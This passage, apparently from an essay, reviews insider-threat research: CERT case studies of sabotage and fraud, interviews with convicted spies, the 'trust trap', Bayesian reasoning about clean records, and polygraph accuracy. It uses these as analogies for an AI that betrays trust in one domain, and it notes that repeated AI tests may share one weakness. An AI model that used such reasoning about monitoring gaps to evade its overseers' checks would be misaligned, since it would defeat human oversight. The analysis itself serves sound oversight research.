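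Most of the figures are in three reports that share the main title *Insider Threat Study*. The first (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) covers banks and other financial firms, the second (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers computer sabotage in several industries, and the third (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) covers newer cases of financial fraud.

| | Randazzo and colleagues | Keeney and colleagues | Cummings and colleagues |
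|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 23 incidents, 26 people: 15 frauds, 4 thefts of intellectual property, 4 acts of sabotage | 49 acts of sabotage | 67 insider frauds, 2005–2012 |
| **Offenders** | 23% in technical jobs; 42% women | 86% in technical jobs; 4% women; 59% had already left | About half were managers; very few in technical jobs |
| **Access** | Authorised users with working accounts in 78% of incidents | 43% still had authorised access | More than half used access their employer had given them |
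| **How the harm came to light** | Customers noticed 35% of incidents; audits or monitoring caught 22% | Irregularities in data or systems (63%), system failure (42%) | Audits found 41% of cases where the method is known; software played a part in 6% |

### Saboteurs

Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the saboteurs had already caused concern at work through lateness, absence, arguments or poor performance, and somebody in the workplace nearly always knew about it. A specific event set off the attack in 92% of cases, most often a dismissal, a dispute with the employer or a demotion. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. One in five had threatened harm beforehand, though usually to someone other than the target.

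One technician told his employer by email that he would do a new task with "very little effort and no attention to detail". He also wrote to a coworker that he might end up hitting the owner. After he resigned, the owner let him keep an email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later he used false accounts he had created to change the company's administrative passwords and delete its entire billing system.

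People like him are poor examples of domain-limited betrayal. He was not a good employee with one hidden fault, and he no longer had a job to be loyal in when he attacked. Likewise, 59% of saboteurs had already left their jobs, and many of them got in through accounts or remote connections that their employers had forgotten to close.

Some saboteurs prepared their attacks while still doing their jobs. In 27% of cases they took technical steps in advance, such as planting a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does damage at a set time or when a set event occurs. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer moved all the programs that ran its production onto one server, which could have passed for ordinary maintenance. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) adds that he tested his logic bomb on the company's system three times after hours.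 He also bullied a colleague into letting him take home the only backup tapes. The attack cost the company more than $10 million and led it to lay off about 80 people.

The administrator had hidden the bomb, but he had been openly hostile. He had lost his old position after conflicts that included a physical confrontation with a coworker. His supervisor had tried to dismiss him, but the owners overruled the supervisor because they had known the administrator for years.

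Not every saboteur was angry. Band and colleagues describe an employee of an organisation that gave emergency services the addresses of people who called 911. He made the systems fail so that he could restore them and impress a new supervisor. A manager looking for resentment would have missed him and taken his eagerness to help as a good sign.

### Fraudsters

Fraudsters fit the pattern of betrayal in a single domain much better. In the banking study, money was the motive for 81% of offenders. Only 15% were known to have struck managers or coworkers as difficult to manage, and only one of the 26 as untrustworthy. One offender, a well-paid and respected salesman who was the best in his territory, committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service.

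Cummings and colleagues found that, on average, offenders had worked for their employer for more than five years before the first known fraud, and the employer then took almost 32 months to discover it. They found no common event, such as a divorce or bankruptcy, that came just before the crimes. Some offenders may have started earlier than the records show, but many seem to have worked honestly for several years first, like most of the spies in PERSEREC's database.

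An accountant in the 2012 study had done such good work that her firm gave her sole charge of two clients' accounts. One client was her supervisor's other business, a staffing agency. The accountant added an invented employee to its payroll and collected the wages for six years. She stole more than $100,000 and had repaid about $23,000 when her supervisor, who was preparing to buy a house, noticed that money was missing. Her case supports the first premise of the argument about AI, that someone can behave well in most of a job and still betray trust in one part of it. It also resembles Rita Crundwell's case, in that both employers let one person handle the money unchecked.

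The thefts were also infrequent. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months and had a known number of thefts averaged 58 thefts each, excluding one extreme case. At fewer than two thefts a month, a supervisor who looked over a random day's work would usually have seen nothing wrong. This supports the second premise, that ordinary observation mostly samples the harmless domains. But the thefts usually left a trace in the accounts, and audits were the most common way of finding them, so employers could often have seen the harmful part of the work by checking it.

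Managers were harder to catch than other staff. Their frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for non-managers, and caused a median loss of about $200,000, compared with $112,000. Accountants were an exception among the non-managers, averaging 41 months, though there were only six of them. Managers had wider access and less supervision, and they could get subordinates to carry out parts of a fraud that looked like normal tasks.

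Some frauds spread well beyond one task. More than one manager altered customers' bank statements and therefore insisted on delivering them by hand, supposedly as a personal service. In the banking study, a currency trader appeared to be one of his bank's best performers from 1997 until early 2002, while he was losing it more than $600 million and hiding the losses in software he had helped to write. Unlike the accountant, he had no record of good trading apart from the fraud, and the bank paid him bonuses for the performance he had faked.

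### Employees who take their work with them

CERT's work on stolen intellectual property describes two patterns. In the first, an employee feels entitled to something he helped make, such as a program or a set of designs, and takes a copy when he leaves for a new job. In the second, a leader recruits others to collect material he could not get alone, often to start a competing business.

Of the insiders in CERT's files, the employee who feels entitled to the work he produced may come closest to being loyal elsewhere. He can do his job honestly for years because he has no reason to steal until he decides to leave, and even then he may not consider taking the work to be theft. His betrayal is confined to one kind of opportunity, and his earlier good work need not have been a cover. But his loyalty had never been tested on this point, so his record is weak evidence of what he would do once his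 interests and his employer's diverged.

The leader's betrayal is usually wider because he has to turn colleagues against their employer while they still work for it. Cummings and colleagues included one small case in which two programmers, who were unhappy in their jobs and wanted to work for a competitor, cooperated because each had access to different parts of what they stole. Such a theft is riskier than copying one's own files because any recruit who refuses can report the plan.

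A sense of ownership can also lead to sabotage. The lead developer of a program that his organisation depended on made sure he had the only copy of the source code. A month after he learned he would be demoted, he wiped his laptop and quit. Police found an encrypted copy at his home, but he did not hand over the password for another four months. CERT counts him as a saboteur, although he too had taken his own work with him.

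### How different the types really are

Saboteurs seem more likely than fraudsters to cause concern by their behaviour before they offend. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of saboteurs had done so, while Randazzo and colleagues give 27% for the bank insiders. But the 27% is calculated as if everyone about whom nothing was known had behaved well. Of the 18 bank insiders with information on this point, seven (39%) had caused concern. Even if those 18 were a random sample of such offenders, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

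Others saw 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled. The banking study's main text gives 19% for the bank insiders, but its footnote contradicts this, giving nine of the 16 people with known information, or 56%. If the footnote is right, the two groups were almost equally likely to be seen as disgruntled. Prior arrests were about equally common, at 27% of the bank insiders and 30% of the saboteurs.

CERT's selection of cases also exaggerates the difference. The sabotage study included only people whose main goal was to harm the organisation or someone in it, and left out those who mainly wanted money or information. A group selected for wanting to do harm will contain many people with grievances. The bank sample also included four acts of sabotage, so not everyone in it was a fraudster.

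Someone besides the offender knew at least part of what was going on in 85% of the banking incidents, compared with 31% of the sabotage cases. Most of those who knew about a banking crime were taking part in it or stood to gain from it, so they had little reason to report it. But coworkers knew in 22% of the banking incidents. Some of these fraudsters may have seemed like normal employees to their managers only because nobody who knew about the crime told the managers.

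The contrast is therefore probably real, but weaker than the usual picture of the angry saboteur and the model employee who steals suggests. The cases of the salesman and the accountant show that a fraudster can have an excellent record, but the studies do not show that most fraudsters have one.

### Comparing saboteurs with spies

Band and colleagues, a team that included researchers from CERT and PERSEREC, argued that computer sabotage and espionage are "variations on the same aberrant behavior". They chose 30 sabotage cases with sufficiently complete files, and PERSEREC supplied the cases of nine spies who had used computers, including Ames, Hanssen and Montes. The team drew one causal diagram for sabotage and another for espionage, then a third showing what the two had in common.

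The common diagram starts with personal predispositions, which include serious mental health disorders, personality problems, poor social skills or decision-making, and a history of breaking rules. These predispositions create needs, such as for money, attention or revenge, and a harmful act may satisfy a need for a while. Stressful events strengthen the needs, and the person's own conduct often causes some of the stress, for example when arguments lead to a demotion.

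In this account, punishment may persuade the person to stop breaking rules, add to their resentment, or teach them to hide the next violation better. Doing nothing is also risky, because someone who breaks a rule without consequences may go on to break a more serious one. Band and colleagues cite the example of Hanssen, who explained away a password-breaking program.

Band and colleagues found worrying behaviour in 27 of the 30 saboteurs and all nine spies. They found predispositions in all the spies and in all of the 60% of saboteurs for whom they had data. Stress affected all but one of the saboteurs but only six of the nine spies. The three spies it did not affect included Montes and Leandro Aragoncillo, the FBI analyst who passed secrets to the Philippines.

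If the CERT team is right, betrayal confined to one domain is rare, because most betrayers also break rules in ways that colleagues can see. Hanssen's case supports this well. Montes's case is harder to reconcile with the team's findings. The team concluded that in every spy case with enough information, an audit could have found improper access to secrets, but Montes said she had kept her searches within her job. Either she was the one spy about whom the team lacked enough information, or it counted as improper some access that an auditor would probably have accepted.

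The method also made similarities easy to find. The list of predispositions is so broad that many honest employees would have at least one. The researchers made the shared diagram more abstract where the two crimes differed in detail, and they checked it against the same cases they had used to build it. They call the result descriptive, not predictive. It plausibly explains how people like Ames and the manufacturer's administrator came to do harm, but it cannot show that spies and saboteurs are the same kind of person.

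The differences between the crimes also matter for prevention. Spies mostly used their legitimate access and continued for years. Saboteurs usually attacked once, often through a route their employer did not know about. Closing old accounts would have stopped many of the saboteurs but not Montes.

### How trust reduces monitoring

One part of the shared diagram explains how an organisation can make itself easier to betray. Band and colleagues call it the "trust trap". It is a feedback loop with four steps:

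1. An organisation that sees less risk trusts its staff more.
2. As it trusts them more, it spends less on auditing and monitoring.
3. With less monitoring, it discovers fewer harmful acts.
4. Because it discovers fewer harmful acts, it sees even less risk, and the loop starts again.

The first two steps each reverse the direction of change, because lower perceived risk leads to more trust and more trust leads to less monitoring. The last two steps keep the direction the same. The two reversals cancel out, so a fall in perceived risk leads to a further fall. Any loop with an even number of reversals reinforces itself in this way, whereas an odd number would push the organisation back towards where it started.

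Suppose staff make ten improper payments every year. If the company checks half of all payments, it will find about five of the improper ones. If it later checks only a tenth of payments, it will find about one, and its managers may think dishonesty has fallen by 80% even though staff are making as many improper payments as before.

The lead developer had the only copy of the source code. His managers had not asked for backups because they thought the request would show distrust. When a new manager demanded them, the developer refused.

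In their account of frauds by managers, Cummings and colleagues added length of service to the loop. Years of apparently loyal work bring promotion and trust. The employer may then relax the controls that prevent and detect fraud, and give the manager wider access. Coworkers may also stop reporting small violations. The manager therefore has more opportunity to steal and is less likely to be caught.

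The loop can also run in reverse. After a serious discovery, an organisation sees more risk, so it trusts people less and checks more. For example, the FBI greatly expanded its polygraph programme after Hanssen's arrest.

CERT's cases fit the loop but do not prove it. In 27 of the 28 sabotage cases with enough information, Band and colleagues found signs of a coming attack that better monitoring could have caught. This shows that monitoring was weak, but not that growing trust had weakened it, since some employers may never have monitored much. At the bank that employed the currency trader, auditors did raise concerns, but their manager also managed the trader, and they were told to stop in case he became frustrated and quit. The bank's fear of losing him is not evidence that it trusted him. To test the loop, researchers would have to measure how much organisations checked their staff over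 several years, including organisations where nobody did any harm.

### What the studies cannot show without a comparison group

CERT's files, like PERSEREC's database, leave out offenders who were never caught. They also leave out most of those who were never prosecuted. Cummings and colleagues point out that many cases never reach court because the loss is small, the crime is hard to prove or the employer fears bad publicity.

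The files also do not cover honest employees, so they cannot show how many other technicians in the same companies were just as late or quarrelsome as the saboteurs. Cummings and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a precursor, under which an event before a crime counts as a sign of increased risk only if a comparison with people who did not offend confirms the link.

Advice based on the cases has the same weakness. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* first appeared in 2005 with twelve practices that, in CERT's judgement, would have prevented or detected the harm in the original 150 cases. Many of these practices, such as closing a former employee's accounts, are sensible whatever the statistics show. But the cases come only from companies that suffered an attack, so they cannot show how many other companies failed in the same ways and came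 to no harm.

An experiment can provide the missing comparison between malicious and harmless insiders. In one described by Cummings and colleagues, Caputo and colleagues asked volunteers at MITRE, an American research organisation, to search its systems for similar information. Some played malicious insiders and others played harmless ones. The two groups searched somewhat differently, which suggests that monitoring might sometimes distinguish them. But the volunteers were acting, and none had spent years earning an employer's trust before deciding to abuse it.

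## What convicted spies said about living two lives

Unlike the MITRE volunteers, convicted spies deceived their real employers, often for years, and some have told researchers what it was like. Only they can say whether their ordinary work felt loyal at the time, but they have reasons to claim it did.

### Project Slammer

In 1983 US intelligence agencies started Project Slammer, in which researchers interviewed Americans in prison for spying and assessed them psychologically. They also talked to people who had known the prisoners during the spying. The researchers interviewed more than 40 spies, according to *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal.

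The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), an early summary of the findings, covers only men, most of whom had volunteered to spy. It does not give the number of men or explain how the project chose them. It describes a typical spy without reporting how many prisoners gave each answer.

The typical convicted spy saw his job and his espionage as separate, and believed that the spying did not really cancel out his contributions at work. He considered himself special and deserving, and did not think he was a bad person. He thought he was only doing what others often did, and that his crime had no victims. He also believed that security rules did not really apply to him. He found them easy to get around, and concluded that if the secrets were important, somebody would have protected them better.

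The prisoners felt remorse only after their arrest, and then mostly about their own stress and the pain they had caused their families. They cared little about the harm to national security. But some had wanted to stop long before their arrest. Once the glamour wore off, they became reluctant and sometimes broke contact with their handlers. Some thought of going to the authorities. Those who were worn out wanted to confess, and others hoped to negotiate a new role working against the foreign service, but neither group wanted to be punished. A spy's wish to stop may therefore come from exhaustion or fear rather than remorse.

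After being pressured to resign from a junior post at the CIA, William Kampiles sold the Soviet Union a secret satellite manual for $3,000 in 1978. He then wrote to a former colleague about meeting a Soviet in Athens. He did not mention the manual, but offered to say more if the CIA was interested. Wilder reports that Kampiles had vaguely imagined the CIA would take him on as a double agent. The letter led to his arrest and a 40-year sentence.

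The prisoners had often told their stories before. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer* (1988), an internal memo, records the team's concern about the growing number of interviews with the people it wanted to study. A prisoner who has already explained himself to investigators and lawyers has had time to settle on an account of his actions that he can accept.

### David Charney's ten stages

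David Charney, a psychiatrist in Virginia, had treated intelligence employees for about ten years when he joined the defence team of Earl Pitts, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow. He later worked for the defence teams of Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, an Air Force master sergeant. Charney (2010), in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, writes that he could visit each man for up to two hours a week over a year, or about 100 hours at most. He also studied published accounts of most other American cases.

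Irvin (2016) reports in *NOIR* that Charney told Pitts he could partly redeem himself by speaking openly about why he had spied, since this might stop others from spying. Pitts agreed to be Charney's "guinea pig". The offer may have made Pitts more candid, but it also gave him a reason to present himself as someone worth redeeming.

Charney concluded that most such spies had been normal, trustworthy people who made a very bad choice under pressure. What they had in common, he argues, was "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". He divides a spy's life into ten stages:

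1. **Sensitizing.** Painful experiences, for example in a troubled family, leave some people more vulnerable.
2. **Stress and spiral.** Problems at work, at home or with money pile up.
3. **Crisis and resolution.** Spying starts to look like a way out.
4. **Post-recruitment.** The new spy feels clever, valued and back in control.
5. **Remorse, or the morning after.** The crisis passes, and he realises that he cannot undo what he did.
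6. **Active career.** Secret meetings become a chore, and he fears that a defector will expose him.
7. **Dormancy.** He stops for a time, perhaps more than once.
8. **Pre-arrest.** He notices surveillance, and may be too exhausted to take much care.
9. **Arrest.** He is often defiant, but may also be relieved.
10. **Brooding in jail.** He has years to think about his life.

The remorse in Charney's fifth stage is mostly regret at being trapped, so it need not contradict Project Slammer, which found no remorse before arrest. *Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, from NOIR4USA, the website that promotes Charney's ideas, describes the spy as "stuck and trapped" and suffering a second failure on top of the first.

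The dormant stage matters most for judging loyalty, because a spy who has stopped can look exactly like an honest employee. Psychology Today reported that some of the men Charney studied went dormant for long periods, hoping their handlers would let them slip away. Christopher Boyce, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, told Congress that spying had brought him only depression and "hopeless enslavement" to a foreign bureaucracy. But spies also go dormant for other reasons. Handlers sometimes order a pause, some spies lose their access to secrets, and according to NOIR4USA's *Benefits of the NOIR Concept*, suspects go dormant when they notice someone watching them.

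Hanssen, one of Charney's own subjects, fits this stage badly. In Irvin's summary, a dormant spy is always at the mercy of his handler. But Hanssen never told the Russians his name, so they could hardly threaten him. He left without difficulty in 1991 and chose to go back to them in 1999. He may well have felt trapped by what he had done, but not by his handlers.

Charney wants the government to set up an office where active spies could turn themselves in. His proposal depends on many of them wanting a way out, so he has an interest in finding that they do. However, Project Slammer's researchers also reported that some spies wanted to come forward but did not know how, and they suggested that the agencies consider making it easier.

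### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder doubts that the people who become spies are as normal as Charney thinks. She says espionage requires a dysfunctional personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity, which means access to secrets and a customer for them. She limits this claim to people who spied mainly for their own benefit, which probably excludes Ana Montes. Wilder describes psychopathic, narcissistic and immature types, and mixed cases such as Hanssen.

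These conditions make one another worse. People with difficult personalities tend to have more trouble with jobs, relationships and money, and a crisis brings out their worst traits. A foreign intelligence officer may also deliberately deepen the crisis. Sharon Scranage, a CIA secretary, had consistently favourable reports when she arrived at a post in Africa in 1983. Two days later she met the man who became her handler. He drew her into an affair and used affection, intimidation and veiled threats against her colleagues to get secrets. Wilder treats her as an example of a dependent personality, but the handler's threats explain much of her conduct without any diagnosis.

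Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who volunteered to spy for Russia in 1994, had no visible crisis. His career was going well and he lived a comfortable middle-class life. According to Wilder, the crisis was his private humiliation at having no savings and being unable to give his children more. Nicholson wrote from prison that loyalty "took a back seat" when his children and his future were under threat. But from prison he also persuaded his youngest son, aged 22, to collect more than $47,000 from Russian officials, and the FBI arrested the son in 2008. This makes it hard to accept that Nicholson had been protecting his children.

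### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), arrange similar factors in chronological order, much as CERT's models do. Their path starts from much the same predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, and adds risky contacts. Stress makes these worse, and the employee starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues. If managers ignore the behaviour or handle it badly, the risk of a hostile act rises. Better management can take the person off the path at any point.

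Shaw and Sellers contradict Charney, writing that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". They report that 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. They also cite a finding that 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with colleagues, before giving secrets to a foreign government. The drinking figure is striking, but the 92% figure is less so because few people get through a career without a bad experience at work.

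In 2015 Shaw and Sellers acknowledged that the ability to predict who will do harm was "not well established". Shaw writes in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* that practitioners have since done much to develop the critical pathway model. In a later pilot study, the model's developers scored three groups. People known to be good averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7.

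The pilot at least compared offenders with innocent people, a comparison that the databases of spies and CERT's case files don't allow. But investigators usually know far more about an offender's drinking, debts and quarrels than an employer knows about an ordinary employee, and this difference alone could give offenders higher scores. The developers call the results preliminary and expect the method to miss some offenders who keep quiet, such as Montes.

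### Three explanations of the double life

Charney, Wilder, and Shaw and Sellers mainly explain why people start to spy. They say less about how to interpret the good work a spy does while still spying. That work could have three explanations.

A spy may keep the parts of his life separate and follow different rules in each, selling secrets on Saturday and honestly reviewing a colleague's report on Monday. Slammer's prisoners described themselves in roughly this way. Or a single steady aim, such as money, a cause or self-regard, may govern everything he does, so that he works well to gain access or cover. Or he may be lax about rules in general, and seem loyal in some parts of the job only because nobody checked his work there.

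The answer matters to employers. If most betrayers are lax in general, closer checks on everyday work would expose many of them. If they keep compartments or pursue a steady aim, their everyday work may show nothing wrong. The explanations also predict different behaviour:

| | Warning signs in ordinary work | Stopping and starting | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate compartments** | Few, because he follows the normal rules there | Stops when the pressure eases; ordinary work does not change | Takes real pride in his ordinary work, and may feel guilty about the rest |
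| **One steady aim** | Few, wherever they would put his access at risk | Depends on the reward, the danger or the state of the cause | Confesses as part of a bargain, or defends what he did |
| **General laxity** | Many, starting before the betrayal | Depends on opportunity; he breaks other rules even during pauses | Admits part of it and makes excuses |

The warning signs often point to general laxity. Before Jonathan Pollard began spying for Israel in 1984, he had claimed a master's degree he did not have, gone to meetings against orders and given classified information to a South African attaché without permission. As a young agent, Hanssen threw classified papers in the rubbish and, when reprimanded, told his superiors that he knew what was really classified. Ames was filing his accounts late before he sold any secrets.

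Montes's behavior is much more consistent with a steady aim. She obeyed the rule against taking documents home because breaking it might have ended her access. Even her false claim to have a master's degree helped her get into the DIA.

John Walker, the Navy radioman, fits both explanations because he habitually broke rules but could work well when the work gave him something to sell. Police arrested him for burgling a petrol station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and military service, according to Shaw and Sellers. He then became a competent communications specialist who won awards and promotions, and by Wilder's account he spied for the last ten years of his naval career. He recruited a friend, his brother and his son to keep supplying secrets after he retired.

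Hanssen's pauses in spying also fit more than one explanation. Their timing matched changes in danger and money, which suggests a steady selfish aim, but he remained careless with secrets during them, which suggests laxity. The pauses would support the idea that he kept his two lives in separate compartments only if he had been loyal at work while they lasted.

The aims of Ames and Montes changed over time, so no single aim fully explains their betrayal. Ames named no price for his largest delivery of secrets, and Montes moved from Nicaragua's cause to Cuba's. Nobody could therefore have inferred the limits of their betrayal from their first motives.

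The evidence that spies kept their two lives separate comes mostly from their own accounts, which their actions often contradict. Nicholson taught new CIA officers and then gave the Russians the identities of many of them. Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, said that each time he took information out, he felt he was slapping his supervisors in the face. His spying was partly a response to how they had treated him at work.

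Scranage's case comes closer to the compartments explanation, because she had a good record and consistently expressed deep remorse after her arrest. Psychology Today reported that Pitts, Hanssen and Regan told Charney about security flaws they knew of and how to fix them. They may have kept some loyalty to their old employers, but Charney was on their defence teams, and by then they had nothing to lose by helping.

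The idea of separate compartments therefore fits how many spies saw themselves better than how they behaved. Some of the fraudsters in CERT's files, such as the accountant who did excellent work for her firm, may be better examples of this separation, but CERT's researchers had little evidence of what the fraudsters were thinking.

### How far to believe the spies

A prisoner's account of his motives can change with his situation. In a 1989 letter supporting a campaign for his release, Pollard insisted that he had not spied "against" the United States. Nine years later he told the Associated Press that he had tried to serve two countries at once, that this does not work, and that he had made a mistake. He was in prison both times, and regret can help a prisoner's case as much as denial can. Even Hanssen claimed that he had played a small part in bringing down the Soviet Union.

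Statements that make the speaker look worse deserve more weight, because few people would invent them to win sympathy. The Slammer prisoners gained little by admitting that they had felt no remorse before their arrest. Walker told his debriefers that spying had been an exciting and profitable game, and joked that he should have killed his ex-wife, who had reported him.

Charney's theory also relies mainly on three spies, all of them caught. A prison psychiatrist would never meet a spy who went undetected until death. Psychology Today concluded that keeping two lives apart "ultimately becomes unsustainable". That may be true of Charney's subjects, but Manuel Rocha kept his two lives apart for about 50 years.

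### Whether the theories could fit anyone

Critics can object that these theories would fit almost any employee once someone had accused him. Everyone fails at something, and if the failure that counts is "privately defined", no outward success can rule it out. Wilder's crises can also be invisible. Shaw and Sellers count both inaction and heavy-handed action by managers as problematic responses, so an investigator looking back after a betrayal can nearly always find one. And if a person with every risk factor never does any harm, Shaw and Sellers can credit good management or some other mitigating factor.

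Shaw and Sellers count Montes's travels as a possible warning sign, including childhood summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a student year in Madrid. They suggest that Cuba may have recruited her in Madrid, but Cuba recruited her years later, through a fellow student in Washington. Their model could easily fit the corrected account too, because the fellow student would count as a risky contact.

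Wilder accepts much of the objection. She warns that case studies make the signs look obvious in hindsight, and that most people who show them will never spy. More than 1.2 million Americans held active top secret clearances in 2015, while the two busiest years of the 1980s that she cites produced only 20 espionage arrests in total. NOIR4USA's *How Core Psychology Also Explains Why People Do Not Become Insider Spies* applies Charney's theory to loyal people too. A theory that explains both spying and loyalty is useful only if it can predict who will spy.

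The theories may still be a reasonable guide to helping people. Offering counselling to an employee who is drinking heavily and in debt does little harm if he was never going to spy. Treating the same signs as evidence of guilt could ruin an innocent person, as the FBI nearly ruined Brian Kelley.

Researchers could also test the three explanations of the double life more strictly. They could compare known spies' expense claims, computer logs and security records, from before anyone suspected them, with those of colleagues in the same jobs. If spies are lax in general, they should have broken more rules than their colleagues, even during pauses in their spying. If they keep their two lives in separate compartments, their ordinary records should look much like their colleagues'. If they follow a steady aim, they should have been unusually careful wherever they expected someone to check.

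## How much a clean record or a passed test proves

Employers rarely have the time or data for such comparisons. They have to decide whom to trust using the records they have, usually some years of work without trouble and perhaps a passed security test. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a claim, shows how much either should reassure them.

### Bayes' rule and the uneventful year

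In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the chance that someone is a betrayer with the chance that he is loyal, before considering the new evidence. If there is one betrayer for every thousand loyal employees, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, which is almost the same as a probability of 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the person is a betrayer, divided by how probable it is if he is loyal. A ratio below 1 makes betrayal less likely, a ratio above 1 makes it more likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and they serve as the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

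Twenty years without incident is weak evidence that an employee is not a domain-limited betrayer, because a betrayer would probably have much the same record. Suppose the odds that an employee is such a betrayer start at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a loyal employee gets through a year without incident with probability 0.99, since loyal people also lose documents and quarrel with their managers. A betrayer might do so with probability 0.97, because he does most of his job normally and hides the rest. The likelihood ratio for one uneventful year is then 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. For twenty such years it is (0.97/0.99)²⁰, or about 0.66, which cuts the odds only to about 1 in 1,500.

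Suppose the employer checks the hidden domain itself, for instance by auditing the one account that the employee controls alone. A loyal employee passes 99% of the time and a betrayer half the time. A single pass then multiplies the odds of betrayal by about 0.505, which makes it stronger evidence of loyalty than 33 uneventful years. Five independent passes cut the odds of betrayal to about 1 in 30,000.

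### When five passes are worth one

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if passing one check doesn't change a betrayer's chance of passing the next. In practice, someone who can pass once can often pass again. Suppose half of all betrayers know how to beat the check and always do, while the other half always fail. A betrayer picked at random still has a 50% chance of passing the first check, but those who pass it will also pass the other four. Five passes then leave the odds at about 1 in 1,900, the same as after one pass. In a milder case, half the betrayers pass nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten. Five passes then bring the odds to about 1 in 3,200, still far from 1 in 30,000.

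*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a real check with this weakness. In the mid-2000s Matthew Bunn visited a Russian institute where anyone leaving the vault for weapons-grade nuclear material had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, radiation from medical isotope production in a neighbouring building set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every insider knew this, and a thief who stole only on Thursdays would never have faced the American detector, however well it worked the rest of the week.

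Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying, and passing a third with an equally lenient examiner would have added little evidence of loyalty. Developers who test an AI model many times also have to worry that their tests may share a weakness, so that each additional pass adds little evidence.

### The research on the polygraph

A polygraph examination, unlike a year of ordinary work, is meant to uncover what an insider is hiding. The fullest review of its accuracy is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The review looks mainly at screening, where an agency tests employees whom nobody suspects of anything specific.

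A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. But truthful people can react in the same way, for example because they fear they won't be believed. The National Research Council concluded that almost a century of research gave little reason to expect the test to be very accurate.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* used 57 studies to estimate how accurate the polygraph is. The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers, many of whom had little to lose when they lied about a staged crime. Only seven sets of results, covering 582 tests, came from real police or examiners' files. Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that the main American science funders normally require.

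The council measured accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for a perfect test. It represents the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Individual studies varied much more. Among those in which about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

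The council thought even the typical figures were too high for real investigations. Laboratory conditions are more controlled than those in police work. In the field studies, some examiners already knew the evidence against the suspect, and the test itself had prompted some of the confessions that researchers took as proof of guilt.

The council found far less evidence on screening. The only study of real screening it found covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and gave an index of 0.81. The questions were about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are very different from espionage.

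In several staged screening studies, examiners could tell that a person was lying but not which answer was the lie. This is a serious weakness when the betrayal is confined to one domain. An examiner who follows up on the wrong question may get a confession to something minor and stop there, without discovering the betrayal. Spies also have more reason than students to learn countermeasures, which are mental or physical efforts to distort the readings.

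### Missed spies and falsely accused staff

To show what imperfect accuracy means for an employer, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than the council thought realistic. The employer still has to choose a threshold for how strong a reaction counts as failing. The last two rows below follow from the council's numbers.

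| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Spies who fail** | 8 | 2 |
| **Spies who pass** | 2 | 8 |
| **Loyal employees who fail** | 1,598 | 39 |
| **Loyal employees who pass** | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| **Chance that someone who fails is a spy** | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| **Chance that someone who passes is a spy** | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,200 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test can reduce both. The lenient version classifies more than 99.5% of the staff correctly, but an employer who tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. Passing the lenient version lowers the estimated odds of betrayal by about a fifth, roughly as much as eleven uneventful years in the earlier example.

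Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. Among the employees, at least 95% of those who fail are innocent. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of the group that has the trait being tested for. The National Research Council found that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold. To show how low the rate may be, the council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. With Earl Pitts, there were at least two, and others may have escaped detection, but even ten times that rate would be well below 1 in 1,000.

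A strict threshold harms the people it wrongly catches. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers practically suspended, sometimes for years, and an innocent suspect can suffer much worse, as Brian Kelley did. False alarms can also tire the people who check them. Bunn and Sagan describe how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences in 2012 at Y-12, an American site that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of investigating them. Investigators with 1,606 failed polygraphs to check might likewise miss some of the eight spies among them.

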